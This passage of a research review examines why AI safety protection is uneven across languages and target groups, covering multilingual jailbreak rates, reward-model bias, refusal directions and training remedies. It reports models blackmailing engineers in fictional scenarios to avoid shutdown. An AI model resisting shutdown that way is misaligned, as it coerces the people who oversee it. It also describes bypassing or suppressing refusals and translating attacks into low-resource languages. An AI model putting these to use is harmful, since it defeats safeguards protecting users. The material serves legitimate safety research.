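| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +6 | +27 | +33 | +38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +8 | +4 | +22 | +34 | +26 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +8 | +13 | +60 | +56 | +55 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +7 | +15 | −20 | −22 | −27 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +7 | +3 | −28 | −49 | −58 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −1 | −3 | −24 | −41 | −53 |

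Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat seem much safer in the three Indian languages, which Xie and colleagues attribute to poor language ability. The researchers count any answer, including nonsense, as a refusal if it doesn't help with the request. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma had better command of these languages and complied far more often than in English. GPT-4o behaved almost the same in every language.

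Protection may therefore be weakest in languages that a model knows well enough to be useful but not well enough to recognize harm as reliably as in English. Consistent with this, Lemofouet and colleagues cite a result in which fine-tuning a model on a new language weakened its safety even when all the new text was harmless. Improving a model's command of a rare language could make it less safe for a time, unless developers extend the safety training too.

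*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write in the language being tested. This helps separate ability from safety because it shows which answer the model prefers even if its grammar is poor. The method still can't separate them if the model misunderstands the question.

### Newer results across languages

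The gap is small in languages with plenty of text. *AIR-BENCH Live* tests models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. By its published averages, the 12 models that answered for themselves scored about 0.04 lower in the other three languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to about 0.49, while GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models did slightly better outside English.

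Protection in low-resource languages may also have improved. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 and found that most gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of 47 requests plainly translated into four African languages. However, 47 requests are too few to rule out a moderate gap.

Other tests still find large differences. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares 12 South Asian languages and reports that safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard, however. If the figure counts prompts with the same verdict in all 12, it could arise even if each language independently matched the usual verdict about 84% of the time. Some models wrongly refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others gave unsafe answers.

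Safety in a language may depend on how similar the language is to English as well as on how much text is available. In a test of small models, *Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that safety weakened as languages became more distant from English in vocabulary and structure. Afrikaans and Swahili have about the same share of web text by Marx and Dunaiski's count, but Afrikaans is much closer to English. Comparing such pairs could show how far similarity to a well-covered language makes up for scarce data. Similarity to a frequently mentioned group might protect a rarely mentioned one in the same way.

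### How far English safety training carries over

A model trained to refuse only in English would give the clearest evidence of whether refusal transfers to other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which English preference training and English reward models improved refusals in other languages. That would not be expected if models learned to refuse separately in each language. Oppong and colleagues object that these studies mostly used literal translations and languages with moderate or large amounts of text.

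They looked for the same transfer inside four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen), using harmful and safe prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A model's internal state is the list of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Subtracting the average state for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, r_en, which should indicate how the model represents harm in English. The same subtraction in another language gives r_lang. The share of the English signal that remains is then

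retained share = 100% × (r_lang · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language move the model's state as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. At 0% they don't move it along that direction, and below 0% they move it the opposite way.

For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations, and negative in six of them when the prompts were literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In Mistral, Swahili had the lowest share of the four languages, at −7%. The amount of Swahili on the web can't explain both results, though the two developers may have used different amounts of it.

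Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful requests but don't connect them to their safety mechanisms. Their main evidence is that literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced nearly identical directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. But the two versions share much of their wording, and both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts, so the similarity could be high even if a model understood very little Twi. The study also measured the models' internal states rather than their answers, so it doesn't show how often they would have complied.

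Better tests need prompts that people originally wrote in the language being tested. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) collects 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers and no close relatives. The prompts are short and cover 11 categories, including violence, racism, family abuse and academic pressure. Zaghouani and colleagues describe how to test a model with the prompts but report no results yet. They also warn that the prompts use standard Albanian, so a model could do well on them and still miss a threat or an insult in dialect.

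### People, places and substances the model does not know

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. This failure may have a different cause. The model may have learned not to recommend poison but lacked the information that these products were poisonous.

Protection can also be weaker for little-known people. Suppose a user asks for a news report in which a named mayor confesses to taking bribes. A model can identify the report as defamation if it has learned that the mayor is real. Otherwise, the request looks like fiction. More training examples of refusing to defame famous politicians would help little, because the model lacks a fact about the mayor, not the concept of defamation. Looking up the name would probably help more.

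Missing knowledge sometimes makes a model less dangerous. A model can't reveal a private person's address that it has never been given, and it can't give accurate instructions for a substance it has no information about. The risk is greatest when the user supplies the missing facts or needs only fluent text, as with a false confession or a demeaning article.

Direct evidence on this is limited. *AIR-BENCH Live* includes political persuasion and defamation, but its category scores don't separate well-known politicians from obscure ones. *RefusalBench* sorts biology prompts by risk, not by how familiar the organism or substance is. Unfamiliar names may partly explain why PaLM 2's filter blocked fewer attacks on ethnic groups than on religions, but Dutta and colleagues did not check which names the model knew.

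Researchers could check this simply by asking a model a neutral question about each person, place or substance, then comparing its refusals for the ones it recognized and the ones it didn't. If it complied with harmful requests only about the unfamiliar ones, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it also complied more often for rare names it had correctly identified, the problem would lie in what it learned from safety training.

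## Evidence from reward models and from inside trained models

Even a well-matched test of behaviour can't show whether one general mechanism or many specific ones produced a refusal. A model that refuses to write attacks on Jews and on Taoists equally often could be using the same process for both or a separate one for each. Researchers have also looked for evidence in reward models, whose scores guide a language model's training, and in the weights and internal states of trained models.

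### How an uneven score becomes uneven behaviour

If reinforcement learning ran until it struck the best balance between high scores and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer would be

odds after training = odds before × e^((r(refusal) − r(harmful answer)) / β)

Suppose β is 1 and the starting model refuses 20% of attacks on any group (odds of 1 to 4). If the reward model scores the refusal 4 points above the harmful answer for attacks on group A, the trained model refuses 93% of them. If the gap is only 2 points for group B, the trained model refuses 65% of attacks on B. The reward model scores the refusal higher in both cases, yet attacks on B succeed about five times as often.

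Adding ten points to both answers about B would not change the trained model, because only the gap between answers to the same prompt affects it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise stresses that preference learning depends on relative rather than absolute scores. So if a study finds different average scores for different groups, that difference would not necessarily affect a trained model.

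### Authors, survey respondents and speakers

This problem affects the benchmark in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), whose eight groups are academic disciplines, such as physics, economics and computer science. Reward models scored 2,000 real abstracts from each discipline as answers to requests to write an abstract for a paper with a given title. In every reward model tested, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of disciplines differed significantly in average score.

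The groups are therefore the people who wrote the texts, and they stand in for users with questions about their own fields. None is the target of a harmful request. Each discipline has its own prompts, so economics could have a low average because something lowers the score of every answer to its prompts. That effect would cancel out in training. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences can be statistically significant. The benchmark gives little reason to expect unequal protection for ethnic or religious groups.

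Elle tested whose opinions reward models favour by having seven models score the possible answers to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with the closest match to people from the American South and people with less formal education. This comparison measures whose views the models reflect. A reward model could favour Southern opinions and still score attacks on every group equally low.

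Elle's other tests bear more directly on protection because their groups are the people described in the text. On BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, all seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. Disabled people also had weak protection in MiJaBench, and disability appeared less often than race or gender in Olmo 3's safety examples. However, Elle did not examine the reward models' training data, and the questions about disability may be harder. Most of the measurements date from the third quarter of 2024.

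Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, changed the apparent speaker instead. They trained reward models on Reddit posts asking for advice, using upvotes to decide which reply people preferred. Then they added a sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a reply. On legal questions, a reward model built from Llama 2 7B scored a reply with that sentence higher than the identical reply without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the less preferred of two replies lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

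Much of this effect is a preference for personal introductions, since the model also ranked replies that began "I am a man." above replies with no introduction 93% of the time. But the stated identity mattered too, as it ranked the woman's version of a reply above the man's 90% of the time, and the Black speaker's version above the white speaker's 79% of the time.

Kumar, He and colleagues also traced where the preferences came from. Different language models favoured different groups before reward training, but had similar preferences after training on the Reddit data. Training on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data produced another pattern, in which replies without an introduction usually won and replies from white speakers tended to beat those from Black speakers. The preference data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of pretrained model. But the researchers didn't count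 how often each group appears in the data, so they can't say whether frequency caused these preferences.

Training can also make a reward model less sensitive to identity in general. When the team trained on extra copies of the data with randomly assigned introductions, the introductions affected accuracy less. Training with racial introductions also reduced the effect of gendered ones, though less than training with gendered ones did. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), another reward model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

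### Stereotypes that cancel out in an average

The more recent *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training. It tests whether reward models choose the stereotyped or the anti-stereotyped sentences in StereoSet. Skywork-8B, a widely used model, chose the stereotype about half the time overall, but this average combined opposite preferences. The table converts the published scores into percentages.

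| Kind of stereotype | Number of pairs | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| **All** | 2,123 | 51% |

The other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely showed much the same pattern. All five preferred gender stereotypes to some degree, and four preferred occupational ones. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, but with only 78 pairs, the result was statistically clear in just one model.

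In a wider set of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred anti-stereotypes. For race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred anti-stereotypes. Among the models with a published score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the seven that preferred racial anti-stereotypes were the seven highest ranked. The finding that reward models avoid racial stereotypes therefore applies to leading models but not to reward models in general.

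Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduces stereotypes about race and religion but not about gender and occupation. This would fit the frequency explanation if the data mentioned race and religion more often, but they did not count the mentions. In Olmo 3's safety examples, at least, gender appears slightly more often than race.

The pretrained model could also be responsible. Higher-ranked reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but this relationship disappeared among models built from the same pretrained family. The gender results depend on the test used. ArmoRM-8B was almost neutral between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in StereoSet of the five models.

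A reward model that avoids stereotypes can still favor poor answers. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five, scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four. A language model trained on InternLM2-7B's scores might learn to change the subject when a user mentions certain groups. But InternLM2-7B's preferences shifted sharply when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the result may depend on the wording of the test.

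The same researchers tested harmful requests more directly by measuring how often the reward models preferred a safe response to an unsafe one in five categories of risk. Four of the five models did worst on discrimination, choosing correctly in 76% to 86% of pairs, compared with 90% to 96% for dangerous information. The discrimination category had only 161 pairs and combined all target groups, so the result doesn't show which groups fared worst.

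### The missing link to frequency

None of these studies compares a group's scores with how often it appears in the preference data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, come closest, but they look at how common words are in English. They took a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. The models overvalued common words. If this carries over to longer answers, a response that uses a rare group's name might score slightly lower just because the name is uncommon.

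Christian and colleagues also found that the models gave low scores to mentions of some well-known groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews. In one model, a word for Black people was among the lowest scored, close to "killers" and "massacres". The researchers suggest this could be a side effect of harmlessness training. The small classifier described earlier learned a similar reaction to group names.

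Such a penalty could make a model refuse more requests to attack these groups, because a harmful answer would name the group and a refusal might not. But it would also lower the score of a helpful answer to a harmless question about them. This could help explain why Llama 3.1 8B refused so many harmless prompts about Jews without protecting Jews better than other groups. However, the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested were not the ones used to train Llama.

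*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) finds that image reward models' scores vary with the race and gender of the person shown, in ways that mirror real-world demographics. This is again only partial evidence about frequency, because a group's share of the population is a different measure from how often it appears in safety data.

### One refusal process or several

Reward models show what training encourages, while measurements inside a trained model can show how it refuses requests. A common method uses directions in the model's internal activity, like those Oppong and colleagues compared across languages. Researchers can strengthen or remove activity along a direction and see whether refusals change.

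*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 11 categories of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as requests with missing information. The directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them had similar effects. The model refused more of the prompts it should refuse and also more of those it should answer. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories together reduced refusals across categories. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it gave a moral judgment or a warning about the law.

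*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a greater separation in Gemma-2-9B, between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were 75 degrees apart (90 would mean they had nothing in common), and removing one direction mainly reduced its own kind of refusal. Separate mechanisms are less surprising here, however, because harmful requests and questions about the model are much less alike than attacks on two religions.

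The two results are compatible if different kinds of request trigger a partly shared refusal process in different ways. Attacks on some groups could then trigger that process less reliably than attacks on others. Neither study calculated a separate direction for each target group.

### Removing the weights that support harmful answers

A model also needs some way to produce a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues found weights that support such answers in three open models and set those weights to zero.

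1. They collected harmful answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled.
2. For each answer they calculated a loss, L = −log p(answer | prompt), which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability.
3. They gave every weight W an importance score, averaged over the answers: I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W.
4. They ranked the weights with negative scores, took the most negative ones, and spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

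Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), so the score estimates the effect of removing that weight. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. A weight with a positive score suppresses harmful answers, so the researchers left those weights alone.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful output. The tests used techniques that bypass refusals, so that a model couldn't appear harmless just by refusing. In one test, the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

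Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harm share these weights, using five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. They chose weights using requests from one category and measured harmful answers in another. They removed requests that belonged to both, so a request for malware that steals personal data was not used to choose weights when the test category was privacy.

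Weights chosen from any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. The sets of weights for different categories also overlapped considerably with each other, but very little with those for answering trivia questions. This is good evidence that a model does not produce each kind of harm by an entirely separate mechanism. But all five categories are familiar in safety research, so the result may not extend to harms that developers rarely consider. The researchers also treated hate speech as a single category and did not compare target groups.

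The weights are necessary for much of the harmful output but can't produce it alone, since a harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and other general abilities. They also aren't used only for harmful output. After they were removed, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The shared weights may partly support answering requests that resemble those the model has learned to refuse.

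Orgad and colleagues also found that these weights do not cause emergent misalignment, so a shared mechanism for harmful answers may not explain the emergent alignment that Del Pinal and colleagues observed.

### How safety training changes these weights

Safety training seems to let researchers remove the weights for harmful answers with less damage to other abilities. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful output while limiting the loss of accuracy on trivia questions. When they allowed a loss of 5 percentage points, harmful output fell by up to 47.5% in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and up to 92.2% in the chat version.

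Part of that difference comes from the chat model refusing more often after the weights are removed. To rule this out, the team disabled refusals and compared successive training stages of Olmo 3. They could reduce harmful output by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after reinforcement learning, with a loss of up to 10 points on trivia. Preference training therefore coincided with a change in the model beyond its tendency to refuse.

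Olmo 3's DPO stage differs from the previous one in its data as well as its method, and the researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. Their explanation gets some support from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training and did not show the same separability. Model size also matters, since the weights were inseparable in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and most separable in the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion.

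If safety training does gather different kinds of harm into a small shared set of weights, that supports part of the general-concept hypothesis. But those weights are involved in producing harmful text, and how well a model protects a group also depends on how well it recognizes attacks on that group.

### Producing harm, refusing it and recognizing it

Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities depend on largely different weights. They repeated the procedure to find the weights for refusing harmful requests and the weights for detecting harm. They tested detection by asking the model whether a request was harmful. The table shows the effect of removing each set from Qwen2.5-14B.

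| Weights removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% |
| For producing harm | 100% | 90% |
| For refusing | 4% | 63% |
| For detecting harm | 81% | 0% |

The model still identified 90% of harmful requests after losing most of its ability to write harmful answers. When its weights for refusing were removed, it refused almost nothing but still identified 63% of the harmful requests. These abilities can therefore be separated, but they are not independent, because removing the weights for refusing also made the model worse at detection.

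The last row is the most surprising, because the model refused most harmful requests without labeling any of them harmful. It also answered "no" when asked about harmless requests, so it may have lost the ability to answer "yes" more than the ability to recognize harm. The researchers could not isolate a similar set of detection weights in Llama, because removing the candidate weights damaged the model's general language ability. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict a model's refusals from its stated judgments. A model might correctly label an insult to Taoists as hateful and still write one on request.

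### Preferences that refusals conceal

Refusals can also hide a model's biases about groups. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of several groups was most likely to fit a flattering, insulting or neutral description. The models often refused, which many fairness tests count as a good result. When the researchers suppressed the refusals, every model favoured some groups over others, in patterns that differed between models and categories.

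Suppressing refusals could have created some of these preferences. Himelstein and colleagues checked this by giving BBQ to one model with and without the suppression, and its bias scores were mostly similar. A larger problem is that the questions forced the model to name exactly one group, so a very slight preference could decide the answer every time and look like a strong one. The study also doesn't compare a model's preferences with how often it refuses attacks on each group, or with the contents of its training data.

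Still, the results show that a model can refuse harmful requests about different groups at equal rates while favoring some groups over others. For example, it could refuse every request to insult a nationality but rate people of that nationality lower when asked to compare job candidates. If a disguised prompt avoids a refusal, the model's remaining stereotypes could also make the harmful answer worse for some groups than for others.

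### A shared mechanism with unequal protection

A model may use the same weights to produce harmful answers to every kind of attack, yet recognize attacks on some groups much more reliably than attacks on others. Suppose it recognizes 95% of attacks on Jews and 60% of attacks on Taoists, perhaps because it learned fewer stereotypes about Taoists. It refuses every attack it recognizes and writes a harmful answer to 90% of the rest, whichever group they target. Attacks on Jews then succeed 4.5% of the time and attacks on Taoists 36% of the time.

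Suppose that removing the shared weights cuts the 90% to 9%. The success rate falls to 3.6% for attacks on Taoists and 0.45% for attacks on the other group. Both groups are much safer, but attacks on Taoists are still eight times as likely to succeed. So Orgad and colleagues' cross-category results are compatible with the unequal protection found in audits.

Conversely, a model could recognize attacks on both groups equally well but favor refusal less strongly for one of them, as a reward model with uneven score gaps would encourage. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could swap the group named in a prompt and record whether the model identifies the attack, how strongly its internal state moves toward refusal, and what it answers. For the second of these, they could adapt Oppong and colleagues' measure of how much of the English harm signal remains in another language, comparing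 groups instead of languages. Olmo 3 would be a good model for this test because its training data is public, so researchers could also check whether the model is weaker on groups that appear less often in its safety data.

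## Trials of remedies

A model that doesn't recognize attacks on a rare group probably needs more examples or knowledge. If it recognizes them but still complies, changing the training rewards may be enough. Researchers have tried both approaches, but mostly for users and annotators, not for the targets of harmful requests.

### Adding and balancing examples

The most direct remedy is to add examples about neglected groups. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured how many such examples this takes for a small text filter that screens requests to image generators. The groups were people who write in different kinds of English, whom existing filters often treated unequally. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 44% of the same prompts in Chicano English.

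The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 standard prompts, about half of them harmful, in five dialects. They then trained their own filter on mixtures of equal size with different shares of dialect, ten times for each mixture. The last column shows the average gap between the dialects and standard English in the share of harmless prompts the filter flagged.

| Standard English in the training data | Training method | Accuracy for the worst group | Gap on harmless prompts |
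|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Each group equally frequent in every batch | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | Equal batches and worst-group loss | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

Each training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so a set that was 99% standard English had only about 40 in dialect, or eight per dialect. Those 40 were enough to remove almost the whole gap. The filters caught harmful prompts equally well in every dialect, and the unfairness was entirely in the harmless prompts they flagged, so a trial that measured only protection would have missed it.

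The task was easy, however, because the harmful prompts came from a safety test and the harmless ones from photo captions. Most of the filters classified nearly all of the prompts correctly. At 99.5%, results also varied too much between runs for ten runs to show whether equal batches beat ordinary training, or whether the worst-group loss adds anything.

The main difficulty is collecting the examples. Kim, Choi and Kim consider fully balanced data impractical for marginalized dialects, so they also tried showing the model the few available examples more often. Generating examples by machine is easier, but no native speakers checked the dialect prompts Kim, Choi and Kim used. Machine generation is also less useful for rare targets, because a model that hasn't learned the stereotypes about a group can only repeat insults it has learned from other groups. But developers may not need examples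 for every group, since the training by Brito and colleagues also helped a group they had left out.

Adding only attacks to the training data could make a group's name trigger refusals, as in the worked example of the small classifier. To prevent this, developers can add harmless requests that name the same group and reward the model for answering them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a reward that puts safety first on harmful prompts and, on harmless prompts, includes the lower of the safety and usefulness scores, so that a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer. If a needless refusal scored 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for usefulness, the average would be 0.55, but the lower score is only 0.1.

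That method distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts but not one group from another. No published trial seems to have added both attacks on rare groups and matching harmless mentions of them to a chat model's training data, then reported protection and over-refusal for each group.

### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Developers can also leave the data alone and change how much each group counts. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted DPO to minimize the loss of the worst-served group. (Their method is unrelated to the reinforcement learning technique that is also abbreviated GRPO.) It works as follows:

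1. Every group starts with a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The algorithm draws a preference pair at random, so larger groups come up more often.
3. It multiplies the weight of that pair's group by e^(η × ℓ × N/N_g). Here ℓ is the model's loss on the pair, N is the total number of pairs, N_g is the number from that group, and η sets how fast the weights change. All the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.
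4. It updates the model on the pair as in DPO, but multiplies the update by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the pairs and group B 10%. Both start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.02. The model's loss is 0.3 on A's pairs and 0.9 on B's. In ten typical draws, A comes up nine times and B once. A's weight grows by a factor of e^0.06 and B's by e^0.18, so B's share rises from 50% to 53%. The factor N/N_g makes up for B's fewer draws, so only the difference in loss shifts the weights.

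Ramesh and colleagues tested a close variant on a model with about 2 billion parameters, using opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to learn which answer was most popular in each country. Compared with standard training, the robust version improved results for the worst-served country and made losses more even across countries. Training gave more weight to the two countries that began with the worst results. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, which would show that a group can be badly served without being rare.

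Focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, so Ramesh and colleagues also offer a setting that balances worst-group and average performance. Their robust method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size came closer to matching the robust method in simulations where groups differed only in size than in those where their preferences also differed. This weighting may be nearly as good for groups whose only problem is rarity.

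Chakraborty and colleagues proved that one reward model can't fit groups of annotators who disagree, and in response they proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a two-stage method.

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then retrains each reward model on its assigned annotators. It repeats this until the assignments settle.
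2. During reinforcement learning, all the reward models score the language model's answers. The next update raises only the lowest average score, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The algorithm then checks again which score is lowest.

At each step, the group with the lowest score gets all the weight, whereas Ramesh and colleagues shift the weights gradually. Comparing scores across groups can also mislead, because preference data determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. One group's model could score everything five points higher than another's for no good reason, which would make that group look better off and could deprive it of updates.

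Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
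| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second group scores 12 points higher than with the unbalanced data, and the first group does no worse. But MaxMin-RLHF's reward models appear to have been trained on equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the gain is only about 4 points. With 50 test prompts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Both teams designed their methods for groups of annotators or users. *TPO* (2026), a newer related method, also aims at diverse user populations. Ramesh and colleagues' method needs a group label on every pair, while MaxMin-RLHF needs only the number of groups and a record of who made each choice. Sorting annotators by taste would not separate attacks on Taoists from attacks on Jews. But a developer could label pairs by target and use the method from Ramesh and colleagues, who say that their groups can also be topics.

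Like any worst-group loss, that method would still not help targets with no training examples. If a target's pairs were badly labelled, its loss would stay high and training would concentrate on the bad labels. This is a serious risk with data like the Helpful and Harmless dataset, where many of the preferred answers are harmful.

Some methods focus on bad outcomes wherever they occur, so they don't need group labels. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) measures robustness as the average result in the worst quarter of cases divided by the overall average. Its risk-averse training reached 0.60 or more in most of ten harm categories, compared with 0.07 to 0.36 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The improvement was similar across categories, so it should help with rare kinds of harm too, but it wouldn't close a gap between rare and common ones.

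### Training for the same answer when the group changes

Another approach is to train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does this for race (black or white) and gender (female or male). The prompts mostly mention the race or gender of the user or of someone described in the request, such as a black or white person asking how to save money.

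The paper first shows how ordinary reinforcement learning can create unequal treatment. Its reward model scored identical responses an average of about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. The response scored higher with the white version of the prompt in 69% of comparisons, and with the male version in 74%.

Most of this preference cancels out in training, but a smaller effect remains. Responses written for white prompts scored 0.33 points higher under the white version than under the black one, while responses written for black prompts scored only 0.15 points higher under the white version. Responses therefore had a slight relative advantage under the prompt they were written for, which rewards the model for tailoring its advice to race.

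The most successful remedy in the paper compares answers under a shared prompt. The model writes 16 answers to each version of a request. Fixed rules then adapt each answer to the other version by exchanging words such as "she" and "he". For each prompt, the reward model scores both the answers written for it and the adapted answers from its counterpart. Training adds a penalty for any difference between the averages:

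penalty = ½(a₁ − b₁)² + ½(a₂ − b₂)²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average scores of the answers written for prompts 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ are the average scores of the adapted answers under the same prompts. If the reward model adds a fixed amount to every score under one prompt, that amount appears in both averages for that prompt and cancels out.

In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but less even in content and tone. It also led to more unrequested comments about race and gender. The new method was about as helpful, and three language models gave it the best scores for even treatment, but these judges agreed with each other only modestly beyond chance.

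The method slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it. After reinforcement learning, all the trained models had a larger gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, than before. When the training also included requests where race or gender should affect the answer, the gap grew as large as with ordinary training. The model also did worse than the ordinarily trained one on questions where the correct answer treats groups differently. On BBQ, even ordinary training appeared to reduce bias, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

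The paper reports no results for groups or attributes that were absent from training, so it can't show whether consistency learned for black and white users would extend to Sikhs or disabled people. It also doesn't test refusals. A developer could pair attacks on a well-protected group with the same attacks on a rare one, since swapping names by rule takes little work. But the consistency penalty would also be zero if the model complied with both requests, so training would still need to reward refusal. The developer would also have to leave out some pairs, because a request can be more harmful when it names one group than another.

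### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Including the reason for a refusal in a training example makes it clearer whether the claim or the group's name led to the refusal.

An early test relied on constitutional AI, the method Del Pinal and colleagues used to produce their safe answers. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether one broad principle could replace a detailed list. They had a language model compare pairs of responses by a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They then trained a reward model on its choices and used the reward model to train an assistant with 175 billion parameters.

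Crowdworkers judged an assistant trained on a short, general principle almost as harmless as one trained on principles that targeted particular harms. Its reward model discouraged statements expressing traits such as a wish for power nearly as well as a reward model trained specifically against them. For many of these traits, only larger models could do this. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues warn that a short principle leaves important value judgments to a model whose reasoning is opaque. A principle that covers all of humanity includes Taoists in theory, but the model still has to detect when a request harms them.

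Anthropic, which developed constitutional AI, has since put more emphasis on explanations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and say the document plays a crucial role in training. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) describes the change as a move away from a simple list of rules.

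*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up on earlier experiments in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same responses cut it to 3%. Training on a small set of advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that imitated the test. Both results suggest that teaching a model reasons helps it in situations unlike its training examples.

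Anthropic has also proposed "model spec midtraining", an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss its intended principles and the reasons for them before it trains on examples of good behaviour. The concern is that examples alone can leave the intended generalization unclear, which is also the problem with refusals that name only a few groups.

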